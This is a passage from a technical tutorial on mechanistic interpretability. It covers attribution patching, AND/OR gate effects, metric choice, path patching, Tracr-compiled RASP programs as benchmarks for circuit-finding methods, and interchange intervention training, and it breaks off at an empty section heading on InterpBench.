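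In the toy model, noising $A_1$ changes its output from 1 to 0, and the sum in the clean run of the AND and OR gates is 2. The estimated effect is therefore

$$(0 - 1) \cdot m'(2)$$

where $m'$ is the slope of $m$. The OR function is flat above $x = 1$, so its slope at 2 is 0 and both heads score 0. The AND function has a slope of 1 there, so both heads score −1. The adder also has a slope of 1 in its clean run, which gives its heads −1 and −1.5.

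These estimates are all correct. Removing one head of the OR gate changes the output by 0, so exact patching of single edges would also miss both heads. ACDC does better only because it tests the second head after removing the first. Denoising helps attribution patching because it measures the slope in the corrupted run, where $x = 0$. The OR function has a slope of 1 there, and the AND function has a slope of 0.

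Hanna and colleagues take the gradient at several points between the two runs and average it, a technique called integrated gradients. Scale both heads of the OR gate down together, so that $x$ falls from 2 to 0. The slope is 0 for the first half of the way and 1 for the second half, so it averages ½. Each head scores −½, and the two scores sum to −1, the full effect of removing both. (Hanna and colleagues blend the two prompts' embeddings and let the network compute everything after that. The toy heads ignore their input, so here we scale their outputs directly.)

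The average slope reveals both OR inputs but not the type of gate. The AND gate's slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which also averages ½. Two scores of −½ therefore show that both heads matter, but a researcher still needs noising and denoising to learn how they combine.

The heads also have to move together. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a version that moves one head at a time and holds the others at their clean values. On the OR gate, $x$ then falls only from 2 to 1, the slope is 0 all the way, and both heads score 0 again. Zhang and Wang treat this version as more accurate because it recovers each head's exact patching effect, whereas moving everything together mixes in interactions between components. For an OR gate, however, the interaction is the only sign that the inputs matter.

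Averaging also solves a second problem. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by KL divergence, which is how far the patched model's token probabilities are from the original ones. At the clean input the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and plain attribution patching would score every edge at zero. The gradient is not zero at the blended inputs. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues' averaged scores produced circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, though exact patching sometimes produced more faithful ones.

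### When the estimate itself is wrong

The neuron with a bias of −0.5 gives a true approximation error in attribution patching. On the corrupted prompt, the ReLU's input is −0.5 and its slope is 0, so attribution patching predicts that denoising one word will do nothing. In fact, the logit rises to 5. *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the method, in which the gradient underestimates edges that matter because the output is locally flat.

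Gradients can overestimate too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated effects with exact ones and found a fairly weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). On the line of best fit, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one outlying edge in a Python docstring completion task, the output levelled off partway to the corrupted value, which the slope at the start did not reflect.

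Zhang and Wang add a correction for curvature. If $M(a)$ is the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$, and patching changes $a$ by $\delta$, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term uses $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. They compute this term with one extra backward pass, without building the matrix. For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each step.

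On the neuron with a bias of −0.5, the one-step correction adds nothing, because a flat stretch has neither slope nor curvature. Using five steps gives a slope of 0 at $p$ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and a slope of 10 at $p$ = 0.6 and 0.8. These average to an estimate of 4, close to the true 5. A sharp corner like this is a hard case for the method because its error bounds assume a smooth function.

The correction often works well in language models. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task is indirect object identification, in which John gives something to Mary.

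| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction increased the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a single step. On factual completions in Llama, even five steps left an error of nearly half the range.

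Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network rather than the patched component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with that of the whole network's response to the neuron. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse overall. They also treat a curvature term that is large relative to the first estimate as a warning sign. This test flagged head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which ranks 7th by exact patching on the names task but 27th by attribution patching. Their correction moved it up to 12th.

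The correction can't recover a missed OR gate, though. It estimates the effect of patching one component, and for an OR input under noising that effect is 0, so even a perfect estimate would miss the gate.

### Gates in GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues looked for all three kinds of connection in GPT-2 Small. They found one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They labelled an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and additive if it appeared in both.

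To check the labels on the names task, they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence, repeating this 30 times for each component. For AND edges, removing two changed the divergence about as much as removing one, as expected if one missing input already disables the gate. Removing a single OR edge changed it little. For additive edges, removing two changed it far more than removing one.

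The OR result follows partly from the labelling, since an edge is labelled OR only if noising did not find it. The AND result is better evidence, because the labelling does not guarantee that a second removal will add so little.

They then matched the components to the roles that *Interpretability in the Wild* had assigned to them:

- AND gates mostly join different functions. An induction head, for example, needs input both from a previous token head and from heads that detect a repeated token.
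- OR gates almost always join edges from the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. They also tend to connect nearby layers.
- Additive gates often combine MLP outputs, and early layers with late ones.

Additive gates contributed most to the output, while AND and OR gates contributed about as much as each other. This fits Mueller's expectation that the effects of causes in neural networks usually add up.

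The labels depend on the size of each circuit. Chen and colleagues kept the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was too small, it left out many additive edges, which then appeared only in the noising circuit and were mislabeled as AND. When it was too large, additive edges were mislabeled as OR. They chose circuits of equal size, which kept both errors acceptably low.

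When the two sets of edges are the same size, the number found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second. This way of labelling will therefore report as many AND edges as OR edges in any network, so we learn little about the model from the counts. Cut-offs also force partial gates into one category or another. The neuron with a bias of −0.5 loses 10 when we noise one input and gains 5 when we denoise it. Its inputs are labelled additive with a cut-off of 4 for both changes, and AND with a cut-off of 6.

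Later papers that reuse the labels include *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on locating mechanisms in models that are still being trained. *CLUE* (2025) uses them to choose what to change when a model should forget some material and retain the rest. It simplifies further by treating additive gates as OR in the circuit to be forgotten and as AND in the circuit to be kept. This is cautious, because switching off an OR gate requires switching off every input, and preserving an AND gate requires preserving every input. But it ignores the partial effects that additive gates always have.

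The gates also explain why a circuit can pass one test and fail another. One input from each OR gate is enough for faithfulness, because the circuit still gives the right answer on its own. A complete circuit includes every component that contributes, so removing it from the network destroys the behaviour. A circuit with only one input from an OR gate is incomplete, because the other input stays in the network and keeps the gate on. Removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate, but a faithful circuit must include all the gate's inputs.

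Chen and colleagues therefore searched with noising and denoising combined. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, and repeated searches gave more consistent results. Faithfulness was generally about the same as with noising alone, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better.

### How the metric can change the gate

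So far the output measure has mostly been a logit, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose "Prize" competes with 49,999 other tokens, all with a logit of 0:

| Logit for "Prize" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Log probability | −10.8 | −5.8 | −1.2 | −0.015 | almost 0 |
| Probability | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 0.31 | 0.985 | almost 1 |
| Is "Prize" the top token? | tied | yes | yes | yes | yes |

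A patch that lowers the logit from 10 to 5 removes half the logit difference and 99% of the probability, but it doesn't change accuracy, because "Prize" is still the top token.

The choice of metric can make one kind of connection look like another. If two additive inputs each add 5 to the correct token's logit, noising either one lowers the token's probability from 0.31 to 0.003, while denoising either one restores almost none of it, so they look like the inputs of an AND gate. If each adds 15 instead, one input alone gives a probability of 0.985. Noising either one then barely lowers the probability, and denoising either one restores almost all of it, so they look like the inputs of an OR gate. Log probability shows the inputs that add 5 as nearly additive, but it also levels off for those that add 15. Accuracy depends on the logits of rival tokens. With a rival at a logit of 7, inputs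 that add 5 each would look like an AND gate, and inputs that add 15 each like an OR gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, regardless of what the others add. It can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the same increase of 2 in a logit may raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it started. When they patched GPT-2 Medium's residual stream layer by layer on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17. A researcher who used only one of these metrics might have attributed the answer to a single layer when many layers had contributed.

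The logit difference can still mislead on a corrupted prompt, where a patch that only damages the model tends to lower the wrong answer's logit and so looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. They consider accuracy a poor guide for exploration but a reasonable way to confirm that the model still gets the answer right with a finished circuit.

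The metric also affects how accurately gradients estimate the effect of patching. Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M and found an error of 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference, and 41% for both probability and log probability. The final softmax adds curvature that a linear estimate misses.

KL divergence distorts the results in another way, which matters for Chen and colleagues' removal experiment. Near the model's normal output, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so removing two equal additive edges produces about four times the divergence of removing one, rather than twice. Some of the large gap they found between removing one additive edge and removing two could therefore come from the metric. A weak additive edge could also look like an OR edge, because removing it alone barely changes the divergence.

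### Mediation and amplification

Path patching separates mediation, in which head A affects the output only through head B, from amplification, in which A writes to the output directly and B strengthens the signal. Some small numbers show how. Let A be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let $y$ be the logit difference:

- Mediation: B = 10A and $y$ = B.
- Amplification: B = 5A and $y$ = 5A + B.
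- Cancellation: B = 5A and $y$ = 10 − 5A + B.

| What we noise | Mediation | Amplification | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Head A, for every later component | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Head B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A's direct connection to the output | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Noising A has the same effect under mediation and amplification. Noising B has a smaller effect under amplification, but a smaller effect could also mean that A sends half its signal through a third component. Noising A's direct connection to the output distinguishes mediation from amplification, because the output changes only if A writes to it directly.

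In the cancellation column, noising A has no effect on the output, even though A affects B and B affects the output. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway. A researcher who keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output would discard A and be unable to explain what drives B.

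Mueller therefore recommends keeping at least some components that matter only to other parts of the circuit. One way to find them is to use an internal activation as the metric. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. It included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation in place of the logit difference and found a chain from layer 0 features for particular numbers, through layer 1 features for sequences of numbers, to layer 2 features for increasing sequences.

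## Testing circuit-finding methods on compiled programs

The Nobel circuit and the two-head gates are small enough to patch by hand, but a person has to choose every weight in them. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, chooses the weights automatically from a source program. Since the correct edges are known from the program, a researcher can run a circuit-finding method on the compiled network and count how many of those edges the method finds.

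### Writing a program for a transformer

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to model what transformer layers can compute. Every RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0.

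Element-wise operations work on each position separately, like an MLP layer. On the input "hello", the operation `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

To move information between positions, a programmer uses `select` and `aggregate`, which function together as an attention head. `select` compares pairs of positions and produces a grid of ones and zeros showing which positions each position reads from. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions. If the variable's values are 10, 20 and 30 and the last position selects the first two, it receives 15.

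Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is element-wise. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it, and the third averages `is_x` over that selection. On the input "xacx", the variables take these values:

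| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph, with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
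3. Translate each operation separately. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP block. A `select` becomes the part of an attention head that determines where it attends, and the matching `aggregate` becomes the part that determines what it copies.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Build the residual stream by giving every variable its own subspace, at right angles to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network.
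6. Fill in the weight matrices.

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so in the third step Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100. A selected position then scores 100 and an unselected one 0, so the selected positions share practically all the attention equally.

A RASP selector can also select nothing, but attention weights must add up to 1, so every input begins with a special marker token, which in these cases scores 50. The head attends only to the marker if it has selected no other position, and otherwise ignores it.

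The compiled network for the "x" program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. The input embeddings use 12 of them to record the token, the position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr alternates attention and MLP layers, always starting with attention, so the network has four layers although the program needs only two. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. In between, one MLP layer writes `is_x` and one attention head writes `frac_prevs`. At the "c" in "xacx", the head gives positions 0, 1 and 2 a weight of one third each, reads the values 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3.

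Tracr can't compile everything in RASP. RASP allows two selectors to be joined with "and" or "or", but a single attention head can in general implement only "and". Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 to a position that meets both conditions, 1 to a position that meets one, and 0 to the rest. Scaling up the scores then sends all the attention to the positions with 2, which is right for "and" but wrong for "or", where positions with 1 should get the same attention as positions with 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the selectors read from separate subspaces, no attention matrix can implement "or" except in very restricted cases. A programmer who needs such a selector has to combine the variables in an MLP layer first.

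### Scoring a method against the program

A test on a compiled network goes like this:

1. Compile the program and list the edges that it uses.
2. Choose a set of inputs and a corrupted version of each. Conmy and colleagues shuffled their inputs, so that each one was paired with a different one.
3. Run the circuit-finding method at many settings, from strict to lenient, to get circuits of different sizes.
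4. For each circuit, calculate what share of the true edges it includes and what share of the false ones.
5. Plot the first share against the second and measure the area under the curve. This is the AUROC.

A method that ranks every true edge above every false one scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 don't always mean that a method ranks edges backwards, because Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between settings pessimistically, assuming that all the false edges in a gap are added before any of the true ones. If a method returns only one circuit of intermediate size, with half the true edges and no false ones, this assumption gives an area of 0.5, while joining the points with straight lines would give 0.75.

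Conmy and colleagues used this procedure to test ACDC, the greedy search that missed one input of the OR gate. ACDC starts with the whole graph $G$ and keeps a current circuit $H$, which it shrinks by working backwards from the output:

1. Start at the output node and consider each edge that enters it.
2. Overwrite what the edge carries with a replacement value, leaving all earlier removals in place. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
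3. Remove the edge permanently if $D(G, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G, H) < \tau$, and restore it otherwise. $D$ is the distance between the outputs of the full network and the circuit, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.
4. Move back to the next node and repeat until there are no nodes left.

For language models, $D$ is usually KL divergence. Compiled programs output lists of values instead of probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between outputs. Once ACDC has removed all the edges leaving a component, the component's inputs can't affect the output, so ACDC removes the edges into it too.

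Running a compiled network once per edge is easy, but CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, has 3.88 million edges, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024).

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the "x" program and on a program that reverses a list. The circuits have 10 and 15 edges, more than one might expect from the number of working layers, partly because the graph splits each head into query, key and value inputs. With zero ablation, ACDC found exactly the right edges in both networks at any threshold above zero. It did badly when the ablation used activations from corrupted inputs instead. The table also gives its scores on three language-model tasks, measured against circuits that researchers had worked out by hand.

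| Task | AUROC with corrupted activations | AUROC with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Names (GPT-2 Small) | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Later year (GPT-2 Small) | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Python docstrings (small language model) | 0.982 | 0.906 |

In the "later year" task, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. A researcher who tuned ACDC on the compiled networks would have chosen zero ablation and then got worse results on all three language-model tasks.

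### The right edges depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the low scores on compiled networks to the ground-truth circuits used for scoring. In the "x" network, the disputed edge runs from the input directly to the working attention head. The head gets `is_x` from the MLP layer, so it needs this edge only to determine which positions come before the current one.

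Zero ablation erases the position information, which makes all the attention scores equal. On "xacx", the head then spreads its attention evenly over the four tokens and the start marker. Two of these five positions hold an "x", so the head writes 2/5 everywhere. The correct values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the edge is clearly necessary.

We can now replace what the edge carries with its value from another input of the same length, such as "caxa". The tokens differ, but the head doesn't read them from this edge, and the positions are still 0, 1, 2 and 3. The output stays exactly right, so the edge doesn't belong in the circuit.

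Conmy and colleagues had run ACDC with corrupted activations but scored its results against the edges that zero ablation requires. This scoring penalized ACDC for omitting edges that had no effect in its own experiments. When Miller and colleagues scored it against the edges that matter under resampling instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

Two other methods did too, after scoring between 0.19 and 0.68 in the original test with corrupted activations. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask over the network's components, and Head Importance Scoring ranks components by a gradient estimate much like attribution patching. Their scores may also have improved because Miller and colleagues adapted both methods to score edges. The original versions scored components and then included every edge between two important ones, so they could not leave out a useless edge between two useful components.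 ACDC already worked on edges, so its result is clearer evidence that the answer key was at fault.

The list-reversing program was probably affected more for the same reason. Each item's new position depends only on its original position and the length of the list. Much of the circuit handles information that is the same in any two lists of equal length, so resampling can't reveal that part of the circuit.

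Conmy and colleagues had noticed that ACDC recovers none of the components that depend only on position when position is the same in both runs. They describe giving the corrupted inputs random positional embeddings, so that position differs between the runs and ACDC can recover those components.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. If the researcher counts working out the positions as part of the task, the zero-ablation edges are the correct circuit. Otherwise, the resampling edges are.

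GPT-2 Small has no known source program against which to check a circuit. In its original evaluation, the hand-derived circuit for the names task recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested it, varying whether they ablated components or edges, whether they used averages or resampled values, and whether they respected the token positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit research, recommends several complementary checks over a single faithfulness score, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

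### More perfect scores and more programs

Bhaskar and colleagues tested EdgePruning, their method of training a mask for every edge, on the same two compiled networks, and it recovered both circuits perfectly. Perfect scores from several methods show that none of them is badly broken on these networks, but give no reason to prefer one to another. But on a varied version of the names task in GPT-2 Small, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges as EdgePruning to match the model's output equally well.

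*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on four compiled programs: the "x" program, list reversal, sorting, and sorting by frequency. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes activations using a few active features at a time. For each head, the method then counts the features that appear only on prompts that use the circuit. A head with many such features probably belongs to the circuit.

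This requires prompts on which the circuit is inactive, but a compiled network has none because it runs its one program on every input. O'Neill and Bui created the contrast by editing activations. If a head's query, key or value weights were all zero, they added random noise to the corresponding vector; otherwise, they set the vector to zero. The edits therefore depended on which parts of the network had nonzero weights, which is nearly what the method was supposed to find. O'Neill and Bui call the task relatively simple, and the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would work on a network whose circuit is unknown.

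Two or four programs are also a small sample. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though one uses 43.

Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that language models would write the programs, because RASP is slow and awkward for people to write. The model they used wrote 49 of the 121 correctly, and they wrote the rest by hand. They later tested other models of the time on 101 of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 57 correct programs when given 20 worked examples and five attempts at each task. It solved 96% of the tasks in Python, so its failures in RASP were mostly due to the unfamiliar language.

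Every program had to pass five checks before they accepted it:

1. It compiles and runs without errors.
2. It gives the same output as an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which rejects some programs that would not translate faithfully.
4. Tracr produces the transformer weights without an error such as division by zero.
5. The finished transformer gives the correct output on the same 1,000 inputs.

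The last check matters when researchers use the program as an answer key, because if the compiled transformer computed something else, a circuit-finding method could describe the transformer correctly and still get a lower score.

### Why compiled networks are easy

ACDC could succeed at any positive threshold because the unused edges in a compiled network have an effect of exactly 0. Necessary edges have large effects, and few edges fall in between. In GPT-2 Small, thousands of edges have small effects, so the threshold determines how many of them end up in the circuit.

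It also helps that Tracr gives each variable its own subspace, as the Nobel circuit does with the copied word, and never reuses that space, even in layers where the variable is no longer needed. Tracr also lines each variable up with the coordinate axes, so one number in the stream might represent only `is_x`. A researcher can often follow the whole computation by reading the activations. Lindner and colleagues note that rotating the axes would hide this, although the variables would still not overlap.

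A compiled network also performs only one task. It has no grammar to track and no other tasks sharing its heads, so a method never has to separate the behaviour under study from anything else. In real models, many components make some next words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. RASP can't express this, so compiled networks don't do it.

Some weaknesses don't show up in these tests. ACDC and EdgePruning both scored perfectly on the compiled programs, but with noising, each found only one input of the OR gate.

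### Squeezing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix $W$ to reduce a network's residual stream from $D$ dimensions to $d$, and kept all the other weights frozen. Each layer uses $W^T$ to read from the smaller stream and $W$ to write to it. Training penalises differences from the original network in both the final output and the output of each layer, so that the compressed network should still follow the original program.

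The "x" network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, and got worse only below that. Since every original dimension has a known meaning, Lindner and colleagues could look at what $W$ did with each one. In a version with 8 dimensions:

- The variables that the program needs, including `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept dimensions to themselves.
- The dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, as the program only has to know whether a token is "x".
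- The position dimensions came to share directions, which is superposition. They can share with little interference because only one position is active at a time.
- `is_x` partly overlapped with the input dimension for the token "x", which carries almost the same information.

Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique, did not similarly keep the dimensions that the task needs. It preserves the dimensions that vary most, whether or not the program uses them.

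The second case, a sorting program, went less well. The program counts how many items are smaller than each item and moves the item to that position, counting from 0. In the list 3, 1, 2, two items are smaller than 3, so 3 goes to position 2. The compressed network sorted with almost perfect accuracy, but Lindner and colleagues found that its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

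They traced the difference to the variable for an item's new position. The compiled network stores it as a list of 0s with a single 1, so with four positions, position 2 (counting from 0) is (0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed network appears to store it as a single number, which takes less space. It used a different encoding even though training explicitly penalised departures from the original layers.

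This undermines the reason for compiling, because the program's labels no longer describe exactly what the compressed network does. The change also couldn't be detected from the final output, which was still correct. Lindner and colleagues call it a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also an opportunity to learn which encodings networks tend to use. For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead pursue realism by training a new network to keep the prescribed circuit.

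### Passing and failing

Lindner and colleagues advise treating a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They worry that a tool might exploit the tidy layout that Tracr produces. For example, a method that looks for variables along single axes would do very well on compiled networks but could fail on trained ones.

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method's failure on compiled transformers is more informative than its success. A method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on the simpler compiled ones, so a method that fails on compiled transformers is unlikely to be much use elsewhere. They recommend compiled transformers for testing methods but not for developing them, because a developer would be fitting the method to weights that training is unlikely to produce.

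That argument is mostly sound, but it has two gaps. First, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a good method might rely on a property that real models have and compiled ones lack. O'Neill and Bui's method, for example, needs prompts on which the circuit is inactive. Second, a low score can come from the answer key rather than the method, as happened with ACDC. A researcher who had applied the minimum bar strictly in 2023 would have rejected ACDC with corrupted activations, the version that did better on the language models. Before rejecting a method, it is worth checking whether the edges it missed had any effect under the ablation it used.

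In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues still listed Tracr among the field's standard benchmarks, along with MIB, a 2025 benchmark that combines synthetic and ordinary pretrained models.

### Uses of compiled programs in 2026

Recent work often uses a compiled network as a starting point instead of testing methods on it directly. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, wanted a method that learns what a circuit looks like from many solved examples, but InterpBench had too few. They took 30 compiled networks from TracrBench and used InterpBench's procedure to train a more realistic network from each. Only 8 of the 30 new networks passed their check that the original computation was still reproduced.

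With these additions, they trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They chose its design using 25 of the cases and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC on the test cases was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version that could not pass information between edges. The difference is small, but it fits the AND and OR gate examples, in which one edge's importance can depend on another. All 16 test cases came from the same kind of semi-synthetic network, so the result doesn't show that this works on ordinary language models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also compiles RASP programs and translates them into more realistic transformers, to study when two networks have equivalent explanations.

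Compiled programs are also useful when a researcher needs two networks that behave identically but work differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One applies a single joint rule to the pair. The other computes "the previous token is a" and "the current token is b" separately and then combines them, much as the Nobel circuit does. The two networks agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters, so comparing their outputs on these sequences can't distinguish them. The experiment instead rescales the activations along chosen directions and compares how the outputs change. With ordinary trained networks, it would be hard to know that two mechanisms really differed before testing a method for distinguishing them.

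Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work in the opposite direction. They convert small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks into equivalent RASP programs. These programs are far too large to read, so the researchers use causal interventions to find a small part of each that is sufficient for the task. The method often recovered a simple, readable program from networks that also handled inputs longer than those they had trained on. Training can therefore produce the kind of algorithm that Tracr compiles, at least in small networks on tasks with a simple solution, even though the weights look quite different from Tracr's.

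## Training networks to contain a known circuit

Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled network and found that it no longer followed its program exactly. Gupta and colleagues avoid compression by training an ordinary transformer from random weights until chosen components carry out chosen steps of a program, usually one compiled with Tracr. Their method extends interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022.

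### Patching as a training signal

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks*, explain the idea with a program that adds three numbers. One version adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the subtotal. Before training, the researcher matches each variable in the program to a component of the network, so the subtotal might go to a particular attention head. A training step then works like this:

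1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source, say (2, 3, 4) and (5, 1, 9).
2. Run the program on the base, but give the subtotal the value it has on the source. This is 6, so the program outputs 6 + 4 = 10.
3. Run the network on the base, with the matched head's output patched in from the source.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its answer closer to 10.

If the head carries nothing, the network answers 9, the sum of the base. If the head carries the sum of the last two numbers, the network answers 2 + 10 = 12. Both networks add correctly without patching, so training on correct answers alone would not rule out either one.

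Write $M^H$ for the program, $M^L$ for the network, $V$ for a variable in the program and $\Pi(V)$ for the components matched to it. $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of $M$ on base $b$ when $V$ has its value from source $s$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

where Loss is squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories. A separate term penalises wrong answers when nothing is patched.

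The training data must contain pairs of inputs for which the swap changes the answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained a network on a program that checks whether parentheses balance. Almost every random string of parentheses is unbalanced, so swapping an intermediate variable's value between two of them usually leaves the answer at "unbalanced", and the network learns nothing about that variable. They therefore built a dataset with many balanced strings and many that fail only one of the program's two tests.

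### What the loss misses

Interchange intervention training patches only matched components. Gupta and colleagues show the resulting flaw with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three nodes, only one of which is matched. We assume the network outputs A + B + C, where A is the matched node. The table gives three sets of node values, chosen here for illustration, with a base of $x = 1$ and a source of $x = 4$. The program outputs 5 on the base and 14 after the swap.

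| Nodes | No patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| A = x, B = 2A + 2, C = 0 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| A = 3x, B = 2, C = 0 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

All three networks have a loss of zero, because their outputs match the program's both without a patch and when A is patched. But in the top row, B and C each influence the output, and their effects cancel out. In the middle row, B takes A as input and does most of the arithmetic. The answer key omits B from the circuit, so a circuit-finding method that correctly reported B would get a lower score.

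Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. It also patches unmatched nodes and compares the network's output with the correct answer $y_b$ for the base:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

where $V^L$ is an unmatched node. With squared error, patching B costs 9 in the top row and 36 in the middle row, so training pushes the network away from both solutions. The bottom row still costs nothing. B supplies part of the answer there, but its contribution is the same for every input, and swapping one 2 for another has no effect.

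The original version of SIIT patches one unmatched node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that this lets the network keep backups. Two unmatched heads might both compute something useful, and a later MLP layer might ignore whichever head's output differs from the rest, much as an OR gate can hide the loss of one input. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead include each unmatched node in the patch with 50% probability, so sometimes all of them are patched at once. Gupta and colleagues later adopted this change, but only after training the networks in their main evaluation.

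### InterpBench and its answer key

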